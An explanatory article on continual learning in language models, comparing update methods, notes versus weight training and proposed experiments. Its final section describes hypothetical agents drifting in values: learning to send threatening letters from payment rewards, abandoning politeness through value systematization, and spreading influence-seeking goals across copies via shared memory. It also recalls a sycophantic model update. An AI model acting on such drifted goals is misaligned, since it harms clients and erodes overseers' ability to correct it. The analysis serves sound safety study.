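To test this, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models and had them learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An unconverted model, which could learn only through its context window, did much worse than when it learned each language separately. A converted model with three extra levels learned both in sequence and did almost as well as the unconverted model had when learning them separately.

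Two languages are a very short sequence, and the model may not keep what it learned after the text ends. In one version of the design, the faster blocks return to their starting values when a context ends, so their changes do not persist. Compressing text into weights can also lose exact details. In one test of finding a specific item in a 16,000-token text, an ordinary model scored 61.4 percent, the full Hope design scored 14.8 percent, and a variant that kept the usual access to earlier tokens scored 60.8 percent.

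### Is forgetting still the main problem?

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen explains that one reason larger networks forget less is that the changes required by different tasks overlap less in wider networks. A step that helps one task is therefore less likely to harm another. Broad earlier training also protects against forgetting, and this protection grows with the size of the model.

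Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting instead got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, possibly because the larger models had more ability to lose. Some of the measured loss may also be recoverable. Another study they cite describes "spurious forgetting", in which a model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the old task, and reports that freezing the lowest layers largely prevents this. Lampinen's case is plausible for the largest models, but most of the experiments above used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a frontier model would forget.

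Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling pairs of image categories apart. Standard networks eventually learned no better than much simpler ones. Repeatedly and randomly reinitializing a small fraction of rarely used units kept the networks able to learn.

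This problem does not seem severe in large language models, since they still learn well in the later stages of training. Lampinen notes that their training already includes techniques that reduce it, such as weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large. Some researchers also attribute the effect partly to the abrupt switches between tasks in such experiments. But a few long training stages are weak evidence about continuous updating during use. A model updated every five hours, as Cursor's training cycle allows, would be updated about 1,750 times a year.

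Lampinen thinks current models are weaker at positive transfer, in which earlier learning makes later learning easier. Later learning can also improve understanding of earlier material, as when learning a new client's billing system helps someone understand a puzzling feature of an old one. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that experience might suggest. They often learn a task well within one context, but researchers have no general method for carrying that learning into later work.

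The experiments on the four methods provide little evidence about whether learning one skill helps a model learn the next. A system could pass every test of forgetting without getting any faster at learning new skills. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model kept its first skill while it learned two more, but not whether the earlier skills made the third easier to learn. To find out, they could train another model on the third skill alone and compare how many examples each model needed.

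### From an experiment to a product

In experiments, researchers choose what the model learns. An office's correspondence includes mistakes, jokes, outdated instructions and perhaps messages from people trying to manipulate the assistant, so someone has to decide what should become training data.

Each update also creates a new model to test. If 1,000 companies each had a model that updated weekly, the developer would have to check 52,000 versions a year. Automated tests could handle that number, but they can miss problems, as OpenAI's did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. General benchmarks would not show, for example, that an update had stopped the accounts assistant from asking clients to confirm late changes to an order.

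Pooling everyone's experience in one set of weights puts privacy at risk. A model trained on Corvane's letters might reveal their contents to a competitor. Separate weights for each company would prevent that, but not leaks within a company. A database can check whether an employee has permission to read a salary record before retrieving it, but a model that has learned the salary has no such check built into its weights. If a client asks the company to delete its data, the safest course is to discard the adapter and train a new one without that data.

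Separate weights for each customer are also expensive to run. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so full copies for 1,000 customers would need 14 terabytes. Adapters 0.4 percent of that size would need about 55 gigabytes in total. With adapters, a server can also process many customers' requests together through the same main weights and add a small correction for each customer, which full copies would not allow. Adapters are therefore more practical, although the developer would probably have to remake them for each new main model.

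Lampinen points out that cost and technical difficulty often limit the use of these methods more than their own shortcomings do. These obstacles should shrink as smaller models become able to do the same work.

As of late 2026, no frontier developer appears to have released a general-purpose assistant that updates its weights separately for each customer as it works. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release the same new versions to everyone, as Cursor does, and their assistants store what they learn about each user as text.

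## Does any one method handle every kind of change?

Researchers usually test a method on the kind of task they designed it for. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods under several kinds of change, the most direct test so far of whether continual learning is one ability. They concluded that it is not, because methods that did well under one kind of change often did badly under another.

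### Eight ways to update a model

Most of the comparison used a single small model, Qwen3-8B, and these methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on correct answers.
- Self-distillation (SDFT) trains it towards the outputs of another copy of itself.
- SDPO trains it to prefer its higher-scoring attempts at a problem to its lower-scoring ones.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the average for the same problem.
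- GEPA rewrites the model's prompt.
- ACE adds lessons to a playbook.
- Cartridges compresses documents into a trained block of internal memory, which the model loads before each question.
- In-place TTT (test-time training) adjusts a few of the model's layers as it reads.

In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the rewriting program starts with a simple prompt, such as "Match each payment to an invoice". It runs the model on a few examples and records each attempt, including any error messages. A second model reads these records, works out what went wrong and revises the prompt, perhaps adding that one payment can cover several invoices. If the revision scores better on the same examples, the program tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

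The program revises prompts that do best on particular problems as well as those with the best average, so a prompt that handles foreign currencies unusually well can pass on its currency rule even if it is mediocre otherwise. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percent on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. But Agrawal and colleagues optimized the prompts for each task separately, so no prompt had to retain lessons from a different task.

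### Measuring the effect of one task on another

Suppose a developer trains the accounts assistant on invoices, then disputes, then reports, and tests it on all three before training and after each stage. These invented figures show the percentage of correct answers:

| Time of test | Invoices | Disputes | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After invoices | 70 | 36 | 50 |
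| After disputes | 64 | 75 | 54 |
| After reports | 60 | 71 | 80 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on tasks the model has already learned. If *A*(*t*,*i*) is the score on task *i* after stage *t*, and there are *T* stages, it is the average of

*A*(*T*,*i*) − *A*(*i*,*i*)

over every task except the last. Invoices fell from 70 to 60 and disputes from 75 to 71, so backward transfer is (−10 − 4)/2 = −7 points. A negative figure means the model forgot.

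Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on tasks the model has not yet practised. It is the average of

*A*(*i*−1,*i*) − *A*(0,*i*)

over every task except the first. Disputes had risen from 30 to 36 before any training on disputes, and reports from 50 to 54 before any training on reports, so forward transfer is (6 + 4)/2 = 5 points. Neither measure includes the jump from 36 to 75 when the assistant trained on disputes, so a method could forget nothing simply because it had learned nothing.

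### New domains and revised facts

In the first setting, the model learned to choose software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then to answer biology questions. Each stage had 500 training examples. Only SDFT ended with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. GEPA and ACE adapted quickly to each new task but did worse as the sequence went on. Each task required a different answer format, and a wrongly formatted answer scored zero, so some of the losses may reflect formatting errors rather than lost knowledge. The test sets were also small (50 to 128 questions each).

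The second setting used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, in three monthly rounds. After each round, the researchers tested the model on both changed and unchanged facts. GEPA learned the most, scoring 0.24 out of 1 on changed facts in the last round, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It had chosen prompts only by their results on changed facts. SDFT learned the changes poorly, and its score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that update weights, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model without a matching loss on unchanged facts.

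GEPA may have had an advantage because it selected prompts using the validation facts, while the weight-updating methods trained on a separate set of 500. The data were also noisy, since many Wikipedia edits only reformat or reorder text. Harrington and colleagues built a cleaner version with only genuine changes and gave credit for partly correct answers. In that version, SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it still failed to learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last round, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. GRPO therefore still learned revised facts better than SDFT did, but noisy data may have caused most of the damage seen with SDFT.

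### Stock returns and chains of actions

In the third setting, the model predicted whether a company's stock would rise or fall in the 30 days after the company filed its annual report. It trained on about 500 filings per year, in order from 2015 to 2020. After each year's training, the researchers measured its average accuracy on the years it had already covered and on the years still to come. A single filing is very weak evidence of the stock's next move, and the untrained model was right about half the time.

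GRPO got worse on both past and future years. If a stock rises by luck, GRPO rewards every attempt that predicted a rise, even those with poor reasoning. GEPA added generic advice about financial analysis to its prompt, which did not help with later years. SDFT stayed at about 0.50 on past years but reached about 0.62 on future years.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The data end in 2020, so the final test on a future year can use only the 50 test filings from 2020. An accuracy of 0.62 means 31 correct answers out of 50, and guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time. Cartridges scored more consistently, between 0.55 and 0.58 on both past and future years.

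The fourth setting was closer to office work, but it covered only two of the methods, each on a different model. An agent carried out chains of actions in web applications such as Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. For example, it might create a label, rename it and apply the renamed label to an email. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate on three-step chains from zero to 40 percent. An ACE playbook raised the larger Qwen3-32B's rate from 32.4 to 46.5 percent, but there was no separate test set for the playbook, so some of its lessons may have been specific to the chains that produced them.

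Every system had a success rate near zero on ten-step chains, but this doesn't necessarily mean that learning failed on longer chains. An agent that completes 46.5 percent of three-step chains succeeds at each step about 77.5 percent of the time, if the steps are equally hard. At that rate, it would complete only about 8 percent of ten-step chains.

### Do reversed rankings reveal separate abilities?

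SDFT did better than GRPO on new domains and stock returns, while GRPO did better on revised facts. If all these settings required the same ability, one might expect the method stronger in that ability to do better in all of them. The weather experiment supports a similar argument, since amnesic patients and patients with Parkinson's disease each failed the task that the other group could do.

But a single ability with an adjustable setting could produce the same reversal. Suppose a program estimates how many days Corvane takes to pay and updates the estimate after each payment:

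new estimate = old estimate + η × (latest delay − old estimate)

The old estimate is 30 days, and the latest payment took 45. Both programs follow the same rule, but the cautious one, with η = 0.1, raises its estimate to 31.5 days, while the fast one, with η = 0.9, raises it to 43.5. The cautious program is closer to the truth if the late payment was a fluke, and the fast one is closer if Corvane has permanently changed its payment schedule. Stock returns vary mostly by chance, while a revised fact is a permanent change. A better program could do well in both cases by estimating how noisy the payments are and adjusting η to suit.

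Harrington and colleagues set a separate learning rate for each method in each setting, so the size of the updates varied. GRPO's rate on the stock data, for example, was about a third of SDFT's. Each stage also involved only about 16 weight updates. The rankings therefore depend partly on how the researchers tuned each method. They caution that the rankings might also change with a larger model, or one that reasons step by step before answering.

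The four settings also don't match the five abilities one to one. Revised facts test factual memory, and new domains mostly test skill acquisition. Predicting returns requires consolidation, but it also involves unclear feedback. The Gmail chains combine skill with keeping track of recent actions. No setting includes a person whose preferences change. None makes the model wait for a result, because the researchers already had the stock returns when they trained it.

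Plain retrieval is missing from the comparison, although it is the most common way to give a deployed model new facts. An experiment in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* suggests how much this could matter. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on 20 invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the original model had the relevant fact in its prompt, 91 percent of its answers were at least roughly right. After training on all 20 facts, the best method in that paper's main comparison answered 46 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly, though by a stricter standard. Retrieval that reliably found the right fact would probably have won the test of revised facts but been less useful for learning to analyse financial reports.

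The training examples also made a large difference. When O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned the model repeatedly on the same sentence about each fact, it answered 1 percent of the questions about earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, the same method reached 46 percent. Distillation on the model's own answers, using the same varied questions, reached 27 to 31 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore beat distillation when the examples are good enough, which is another reason not to treat a method's ranking as fixed.

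### Repeating the first test

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, repeated the sequence of tools, finance and biology with seven of the eight methods, running each three times. They also tested their new method, EFRE. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any training and after the final stage. The backward transfer figures are calculated from their results using the formula above.

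| Method | Tools | Finance | Biology | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58 → 58 | 24 → 10 | 30 → 37 | −10.7 |
| SDFT | 57 → 62 | 24 → 69 | 30 → 43 | −1.2 |
| SDPO | 58 → 65 | 24 → 58 | 30 → 53 | −2.3 |
| GRPO | 58 → 51 | 26 → 66 | 34 → 50 | −8.5 |
| GEPA | 55 → 57 | 23 → 28 | 32 → 36 | −12.1 |
| ACE | 54 → 53 | 23 → 35 | 32 → 38 | −4.3 |
| In-place TTT | 58 → 31 | 24 → 22 | 30 → 34 | −11.3 |
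| EFRE | 55 → 66 | 23 → 68 | 32 → 55 | +0.4 |

SDFT again kept what it had learned. Like SDPO and GEPA, it also finished above its starting scores on all three tasks. Liu and colleagues describe a different form of SDPO, which trains the model towards a copy of itself that has seen feedback, and this may explain SDPO's better result. Finishing above the starting score is a weak test, because a method can pass it after losing most of what it gained, as GEPA did in finance. Its score there started at 23 percent, rose to 53, and then fell to 28 after the biology stage.

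SDFT had mixed results in other experiments. In *iSDFT* (2026), a much smaller model trained with SDFT gained 23.5 points on science questions, while its score on an earlier tool-use task never fell by more than 4.1 points. But in *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), Chavan, Sareen and colleagues found that SDFT caused broad losses when they trained Qwen3-8B on examples with long written reasoning. The model often stopped producing working code or following formatting instructions. They prevented much of this damage by blocking changes to the parts of each weight matrix that most affect its output.

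### Combining methods

EFRE reduces GEPA's forgetting by keeping several prompts instead of one. Each prompt has a record of up to 20 recent examples that it handled successfully. A revision must improve results on the new task and keep at least 90 percent of the prompt's score on its recorded examples. If a revision fails the second check, the program tries to revise another prompt, and if no existing prompt can be revised successfully, it writes a new one. For each question, a model chooses which prompt to use.

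The EFRE results in the table used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to write the revisions. When Qwen3-8B revised its own prompts, the three final scores averaged 58.8 percent, about the same as for SDFT and SDPO. Still, EFRE shows that text-based methods don't have to overwrite old lessons. Liu and colleagues also compared EFRE with GEPA, ACE and plain history on Continual Learning Bench, using GPT-5.6 Luna in every role. EFRE scored highest or tied for highest in all six sequences, which range from database queries to poker, so one method can lead across different kinds of learning.

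*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines changes to text with changes to weights. Its method, Fast-Slow Training, uses GEPA to improve a set of prompts, trains the weights for a few steps by reinforcement learning with those prompts, and repeats. The prompts can quickly absorb details of the current task, so the weights don't have to change as much.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on fact-checking, then on predicting the output of computer programs, then on physics. In the second stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, from 18.5 to 21.1 percent. A combined method, which updated the prompts along with the weights, raised it by 21.3 points, to 39.8 percent. Every version tested kept its fact-checking ability about equally well, so forgetting did not explain the difference. Replaying old examples did not help, nor did penalizing the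 model for moving away from its original behaviour. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone had trouble learning the next task, and the combined method largely removed that trouble.

Tiwari and colleagues did not test revised facts or stock returns. Their method might do well on revised facts, where GEPA and GRPO both did well, if it also checked that unchanged facts were preserved. It looks less promising for stock returns, where GEPA and GRPO both did badly. A system that handled all four of Harrington's settings might need something like SDFT for noisy evidence and a searchable store for individual facts. Its success would not show that continual learning is one ability, because a different component could handle each setting.

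## Can separate memory modules replace learning in the weights?

A system with a different component for each kind of learning could leave the language model frozen or include a component that occasionally retrains it. Some researchers expect a frozen model with a long context window, notes and software tools to learn nearly everything a job requires. Others think open-ended learning, the kind that produces new sciences, has to change the weights. A recent proposal combines notes for fast learning with occasional retraining.

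### The case for notes around a frozen model

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a LessWrong post, supposes that nobody finds a good way to update weights during use. A model could still write two kinds of text at the end of each task. Short memories, such as a company's preference for messages in German, would stay in the context window permanently. Longer documentation would go on disk, where the model could look it up.

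The post roughly estimates how long this could last, assuming a window of a million tokens and tasks that each need half of it. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a new model, which would start with the old notes, compress them and continue adding to them. The post treats 1,000 tokens per task as close to a worst case. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

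In this scheme, the notes contain what is specific to one workplace, and general ability improves only with the next release. People have to move knowledge into long-term memory because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. A model that can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens in its context and read documentation in seconds might not need to.

Writing good notes is hard because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know. The post suggests training this skill by reinforcement learning. A model would do a task and write notes, then new copies would attempt other tasks with those notes. The reward would depend on the results of all the tasks, with a penalty for long notes. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that models would learn when to ignore a note. The author had not tried this.

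The size of the context window may also matter less than it seems. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a program stores a long input as a variable, and the model writes code to search it and calls copies of itself on parts of the text. This improved results on long inputs even without extra training. With GPT-5, the median cost stayed about the same, but each run took several times longer.

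Another commenter objects that notes cannot supply deep skills. A model can read the rules of chess and play a passable game, and the post's author expects it to improve by writing down its mistakes. The commenter sets a higher standard, that a model should play as well as the best humans after a similar amount of experience. Models did not seem to be on course to meet it, because consulting notes relies on skills they already have. The obstacle is the lack of a method for storing a deep skill in a model's changing internal state, not hardware. The commenter estimates that a model could keep 85 gigabytes of this state for each user and read all of it for every token, at a cost of about $10 per million tokens.

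Learning one company's billing habits is closer to learning the rules of chess than to becoming a grandmaster, so the objection matters less for the accounts assistant than for a system that has to master a new field.

### Why Byrnes thinks the weights must change

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the best-developed argument against relying on notes. It starts from the difference between information and knowledge. Someone who owns a shelf of unread mathematics textbooks has plenty of information but can't do the mathematics. Byrnes imagines a woman who spends weeks learning linear algebra, the study of vectors and matrices, and fills a notepad along the way. If she sent the notepad back in time to herself, her earlier self would still need weeks of study, because the notes make sense only to someone whose brain has already changed.

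On this view, a frozen model is always in the position of the earlier self. It writes one token at a time, and each token takes one run through its layers, called a forward pass. In every pass, the model has to interpret the textbook and its own notes with the same weights. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, so the model would have to work out one concept after another before it could choose a useful token. Byrnes doubts that any textbook could make this possible within a fixed number of layers.

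A network might instead learn to imitate a learning process. Byrnes considers a deep Q-network, a program that learns video games by trial and error, adjusting its weights as it plays. Suppose a researcher trains a second network to imitate the first one's progress at the game *Breakout* over a million steps, then freezes the imitator's weights and lets it continue alone. The original could keep improving over the next ten million steps. To match it, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes, each building on the last, using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few such changes, but not millions.

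For the same reason, no set of notes could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5. GPT-5's extra ability came from training, and Byrnes thinks a model without it could not gain it by reading a document.

The argument leads to a thought experiment in which two groups work in isolation for 100 years. The first is a large group of brilliant people, who could emerge with whole new fields of science, just as humanity developed language, mathematics and science without an outside teacher. The second is a sealed data centre full of AI researchers that run on frozen models. Byrnes expects them to keep recombining concepts from their training. Over a single minute the two groups might look alike, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

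Byrnes also doubts that adding weight updates to language models would be enough. The models would have no text about the new field to train on, and Byrnes does not expect training on their own output to give them useful new concepts. So the argument is partly about language models in general, not just about where they store what they learn.

### Can notes build on one another?

Critics reply that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one forward pass. A network with 100 layers can take about 100 sequential steps for each token. But each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to a million sequential steps. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to how it reads, and use that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors.

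However, only the written token gets back to the first layer. If the model chooses among 200,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, so a million tokens hold at most 2.2 megabytes, far less than the weights of a large model. But a linear algebra textbook fits in that space, and people learn the subject from textbooks, so capacity is not the main problem, at least for one field. The disagreement is about whether a frozen model can use what the notes contain.

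Byrnes answers that the model's own explanation is like another page of a textbook, which the model has to decipher from scratch on its next forward pass. A critic responds that reinforcement learning could teach models to write explanations they can absorb quickly, and to look for another when one makes no sense. Neither side can settle this by reasoning alone, and the GPT-2 example doesn't settle it either, because GPT-2 read too poorly to show what a stronger model could do with good notes. In Epoch AI's board-game tests, more capable models did gain more from their notes, but the test had also changed.

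Agents can also write programs and train other models. An agent that never learned to play chess well from notes could write a chess program, let it train by playing against itself, and consult it before every move. Agents in the sealed data centre could train their own successors. This is a good argument that frozen models could build a system that learns. Such a system might escape the limits Byrnes describes, but only because some network's weights would be changing. Byrnes expects real continual learning to arrive in roughly this form, as code that runs a training process.

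### What new mathematics shows

Early in 2026, Byrnes cited an apparent consensus among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Since then, AI systems have proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Models with frozen weights contributed by building long arguments from intermediate results, which is good evidence that written steps can produce something new and difficult. Lampinen likewise notes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that a model may learn a new area less efficiently than a mathematician but still reach new insights there.

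Proving a hard theorem is different from developing a new field. A proof usually starts from a precisely stated question, and a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, can tell the agents whether they have succeeded. The nineteenth-century mathematicians who developed linear algebra had to decide which objects were worth defining, and no program could confirm that the matrix was a good idea. Later mathematicians learned to think in those terms, which helped them find the next useful definitions. A proof that agents complete in days or weeks doesn't show whether they could continue this process for decades.

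The new results expose a weakness in Byrnes's position. When a frozen model succeeds at something difficult, one can nearly always say that it recombined ideas from its training. Byrnes already says this about software jobs that take a person eight hours, arguing that someone who had read billions of lines of code could do them without learning anything. Unless Byrnes specifies in advance what would count as a new concept, no success by a frozen model could be evidence against the argument.

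### Fast notes and slow training

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose combining notes with learning in the weights. The paper, which grew out of a 2025 seminar on continual learning, describes a design but doesn't test it. In this design, a core model holds general knowledge and skills. Working memory holds what is currently relevant, including the user's request, retrieved memories and intermediate reasoning. Long-term memory keeps facts, events and experiences between sessions.

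The system alternates between working and training. While working, it reads a request into working memory, decides whether to search long-term memory, acts, and decides what to save. Between jobs, and only after it has gathered enough experience, it trains the core model by replaying saved memories. It can then compress or delete the memories that the core model has learned. The accounts assistant, for example, would note each billing dispute immediately. After sixty disputes, a training run could teach the core model to ask for written confirmation of late changes, and the assistant would no longer need a note to remind it.

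The two forms of storage have nearly opposite strengths, according to the paper's comparison of memory types:

| Property | Raw records, such as text | Memory in a network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Grows with each record | Limited by the network's size |
| Risk of disturbing other memories | Low | High |
| Deleting one item | Easy | Difficult |
| Cost of retrieval | Grows with the number of records | Depends on the network's size |
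| Use in new situations | Limited | Good |

Dorovatas and colleagues argue against relying on either separate memory modules or weight updates alone. Long contexts take a lot of compute, and models reason less well as the context grows, while retrieval can fail because of small differences in wording. Constant weight updates also take a lot of compute, need careful tuning each time and cause forgetting. Rare updates would reduce the forgetting, though the researchers don't expect them to eliminate it.

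Some experimental evidence supports combining the two. In the Fast-Slow Training experiments, a model that updated its prompts as well as its weights learned a second task far better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. But the researchers chose the tasks and supplied the scores. A deployed system would have to decide for itself which experiences to train on, and Dorovatas and colleagues list among the open problems what to store and how to judge its value over long periods. If the assistant drew the wrong lesson from its sixty disputes, training on it would make it harder to remove.

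The design would answer Byrnes only if the training run gave the core model concepts it could build on. Dorovatas and colleagues intend the training run to produce general abilities, beyond memorized cases, but this part of the design most needs testing.

### Is the boundary itself the problem?

Dorovatas and colleagues keep the context window and the weights separate and move knowledge between them in stages. Lampinen considers whether existing methods, such as notes, retrieval and distillation, will be enough once it is practical to combine them, or whether the sharp boundary between the context window and the weights is itself an obstacle and a system needs several kinds of learning working together at every timescale. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a related criticism, describing the weights and the context window as two superhuman memories with no pathway between them.

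A boundary forces the system to decide what to save before it knows what will matter. When a dispute with Corvane ends, the assistant might record the agreed price and leave out an odd remark about a new supplier. If Corvane cancelled its orders three months later, that remark could be the best clue to why. Saving the full correspondence would keep the remark, but the assistant would still need some reason to look for it.

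*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that the boundary could fade as releases become more frequent. If a new model inherited its predecessor's lessons every hour, this would be hard to distinguish from continual learning. More frequent training would shorten the delay, but each new model would still inherit only what the notes or training data contained. The Hope design, in which different blocks of weights update at different speeds, goes further towards what Lampinen describes. Its evidence comes from short experiments, so it is too early to tell whether removing the boundary helps over months of work.

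### Five parts that have to work together

Even if separate modules supplied all five abilities, the system might not learn well. After the auditor's report, the assistant has to recall the relevant entries, work out which practice caused the error, turn this into a general rule, change its procedure and explain the change in the way the manager now prefers. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

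Mistakes can also spread from one part to the next. If the assistant blames the wrong practice, it may write a false rule, follow it in hundreds of later entries, and then train on the results. One part can also reach a correct conclusion that another fails to use. In the wholesale simulation, agents that identified the cause of falling orders often failed to act on it promptly.

This objection applies to any system that has to coordinate the five abilities, including one whose weights change. It is a reason to test the whole system as well as its parts, but it doesn't show that the learning must happen in the weights. Developers can also train the parts together. For example, *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding notes based on how well later copies perform, so an accurate note gets no reward if no copy uses it.

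### An experiment that could decide

Byrnes has described a direct test. A developer would train a model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then put several textbooks on the subject in its context window. The model would pass if it could answer hard questions that the books don't answer and develop the subject further. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. The developer would have to train the model from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, telling a modern model to ignore its later knowledge doesn't reliably work.

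Two smaller experiments come close. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion parameters only on text suitable for American pupils up to Grade 5, the end of elementary school. Three worked examples for each type of problem slightly improved its elementary mathematics but not its harder mathematics, and written explanations had no effect on either.

This seems to support Byrnes, but changing the weights did not help much either. Reinforcement learning on problems from all grades worked no better than the same training on elementary problems. That method strengthens successes the model already has, and the model may have had few on the higher-grade problems. Li and colleagues did not try ordinary training on higher-grade textbooks, which would be a fairer test of weight-level learning. They also caution that in-context learning may be weaker in a model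 of this size.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, then showed it example Python programs. Given 100 attempts at each new problem, it solved only those that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. For example, given a function that shifted letters forward by five places, it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. Some later knowledge had leaked into its training text, including details of the Second World War.

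Levine and colleagues also found that performance improved slowly but steadily as models of this kind got larger. This trend is more informative than the low scores, because Byrnes's argument would look much weaker if the trend continued until such models could write long programs, and stronger if it levelled off. Levine and colleagues mention a harder test from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would show that a model can make a great discovery, but not that it can keep building on its own discoveries.

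To separate the positions, researchers could train one strong model without linear algebra and give copies of it the same textbooks, exercises and computing budget for several months:

- One copy stays frozen. It can write notes and programs but cannot train any network.
- Another trains its weights on the textbooks and its own practice, and keeps no notes.
- A third writes notes and occasionally trains on them, as Dorovatas and colleagues propose.

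The researchers would then remove all outside help and ask each copy to develop further subjects, each depending on the one before. If the frozen copy kept up throughout, notes would be enough. If it did well at first and then stalled while the other two continued, Byrnes would be right about the weights. If the third copy went furthest, that would support the combined design. If all three stalled, that would support Byrnes's wider doubt about language models, although Lampinen's boundary could also explain the result.

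To find out where the knowledge was, the researchers could also give the third copy's notes to a fresh frozen model, much as the woman in Byrnes's example sends her notepad back in time. If the fresh model soon did as well as the third copy, the notes would contain most of what that copy had learned. If it could quote the notes but not solve the next problem, the missing knowledge would be in the third copy's weights.

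## Which kinds of learning make alignment and oversight harder?

If a client praises the accounts assistant for waiving a late fee, the assistant might learn that this client values goodwill, or it might learn to waive every fee. Such learning can affect alignment (how well a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users want) and oversight (people's ability to see what the system is doing and correct it). The danger depends on what the system learns, where it stores the result and who teaches it.

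### Five questions about each ability

The table roughly compares the five abilities. Several answers depend on whether the system stores what it learns as text or in its weights.

| Ability | Can people read what it learned? | Can they undo it? | How far can it move the system? | How many copies share it? | Who supplies the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | Yes, in notes | Usually, by deleting the note | Usually not far | One user or team | Users, documents, incoming messages |
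| Skill acquisition | Written steps easily, code with effort | Yes, if it is in a file | Far, if the skill includes risky actions | Everyone who uses the skill library | Tests and successful attempts |
| Consolidation | The rule, but not always its effects | Partly, because later rules may build on it | Far, because a rule applies to new cases | One team, or more if they pool lessons | The agent's own reading of events |
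| Credit assignment | Written explanations yes, reward training no | Notes easily, weights only by restoring an old version | Far, if the reward favours the wrong behaviour | All users, if it trains a shared model | Clicks, ratings, payments and other outcomes |
| Preference updating | Profiles yes, training no | Profiles easily, weights only by restoring an old version | Far, because it changes what the system aims for | One user for a profile, all users for training | Users, who may reward flattery |

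Factual memory is usually the least risky of the five kinds of learning, and training a shared model on live rewards is the most risky. If the assistant remembers the wrong address for Corvane, some letters go to the wrong place, while a wrong lesson about what earns approval can affect every letter it writes. Training a shared model on live rewards also combines the worst answers in the table, because nobody can read what the model learned, every user receives it, and the people supplying the rewards may not know that they are teaching anything.

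Restoring an old version works, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it also removes everything useful the model has learned since.

### How an agent's values could change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), the third post in the LessWrong series on continual learning, describes three ways an agent's goals could change after release. These are mostly predictions about systems that learn more than today's do.

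One risk comes from training signals that the developer did not choose. A developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the rewards come from the job itself. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time. Similarly, an assistant rewarded when payments arrive promptly might learn that threatening letters work. The post also cites the OpenClaw-RL experiment, in which one simulated user wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written. The agent learned this preference, which few developers would have chosen to teach it.

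Reflection can also change an agent's values. An agent trained to be both helpful and honest will sometimes find that it can't be both, and may decide which matters more. It may also come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done this. The accounts assistant might conclude that accurate books, polite letters and prompt invoices all serve to protect the firm's cash, and then stop being polite whenever it costs money.

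New beliefs could have similar effects. A model that values conscious welfare might decide that consciousness does not exist, and it is hard to predict what it would value next. A continual learner can save such conclusions and act on them later. According to the post, other researchers disagree about whether agents will question their main goals at all, since an agent can think hard about how to do a job without asking whether it is worth doing.

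Values could also spread through shared memory. If many copies of an assistant read the same notes, one copy's conclusion can influence all of them. The post cites AI safety researcher Alex Mallen's argument that some goals are especially likely to spread this way. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to other copies, unlike one that only wants to finish today's invoices.

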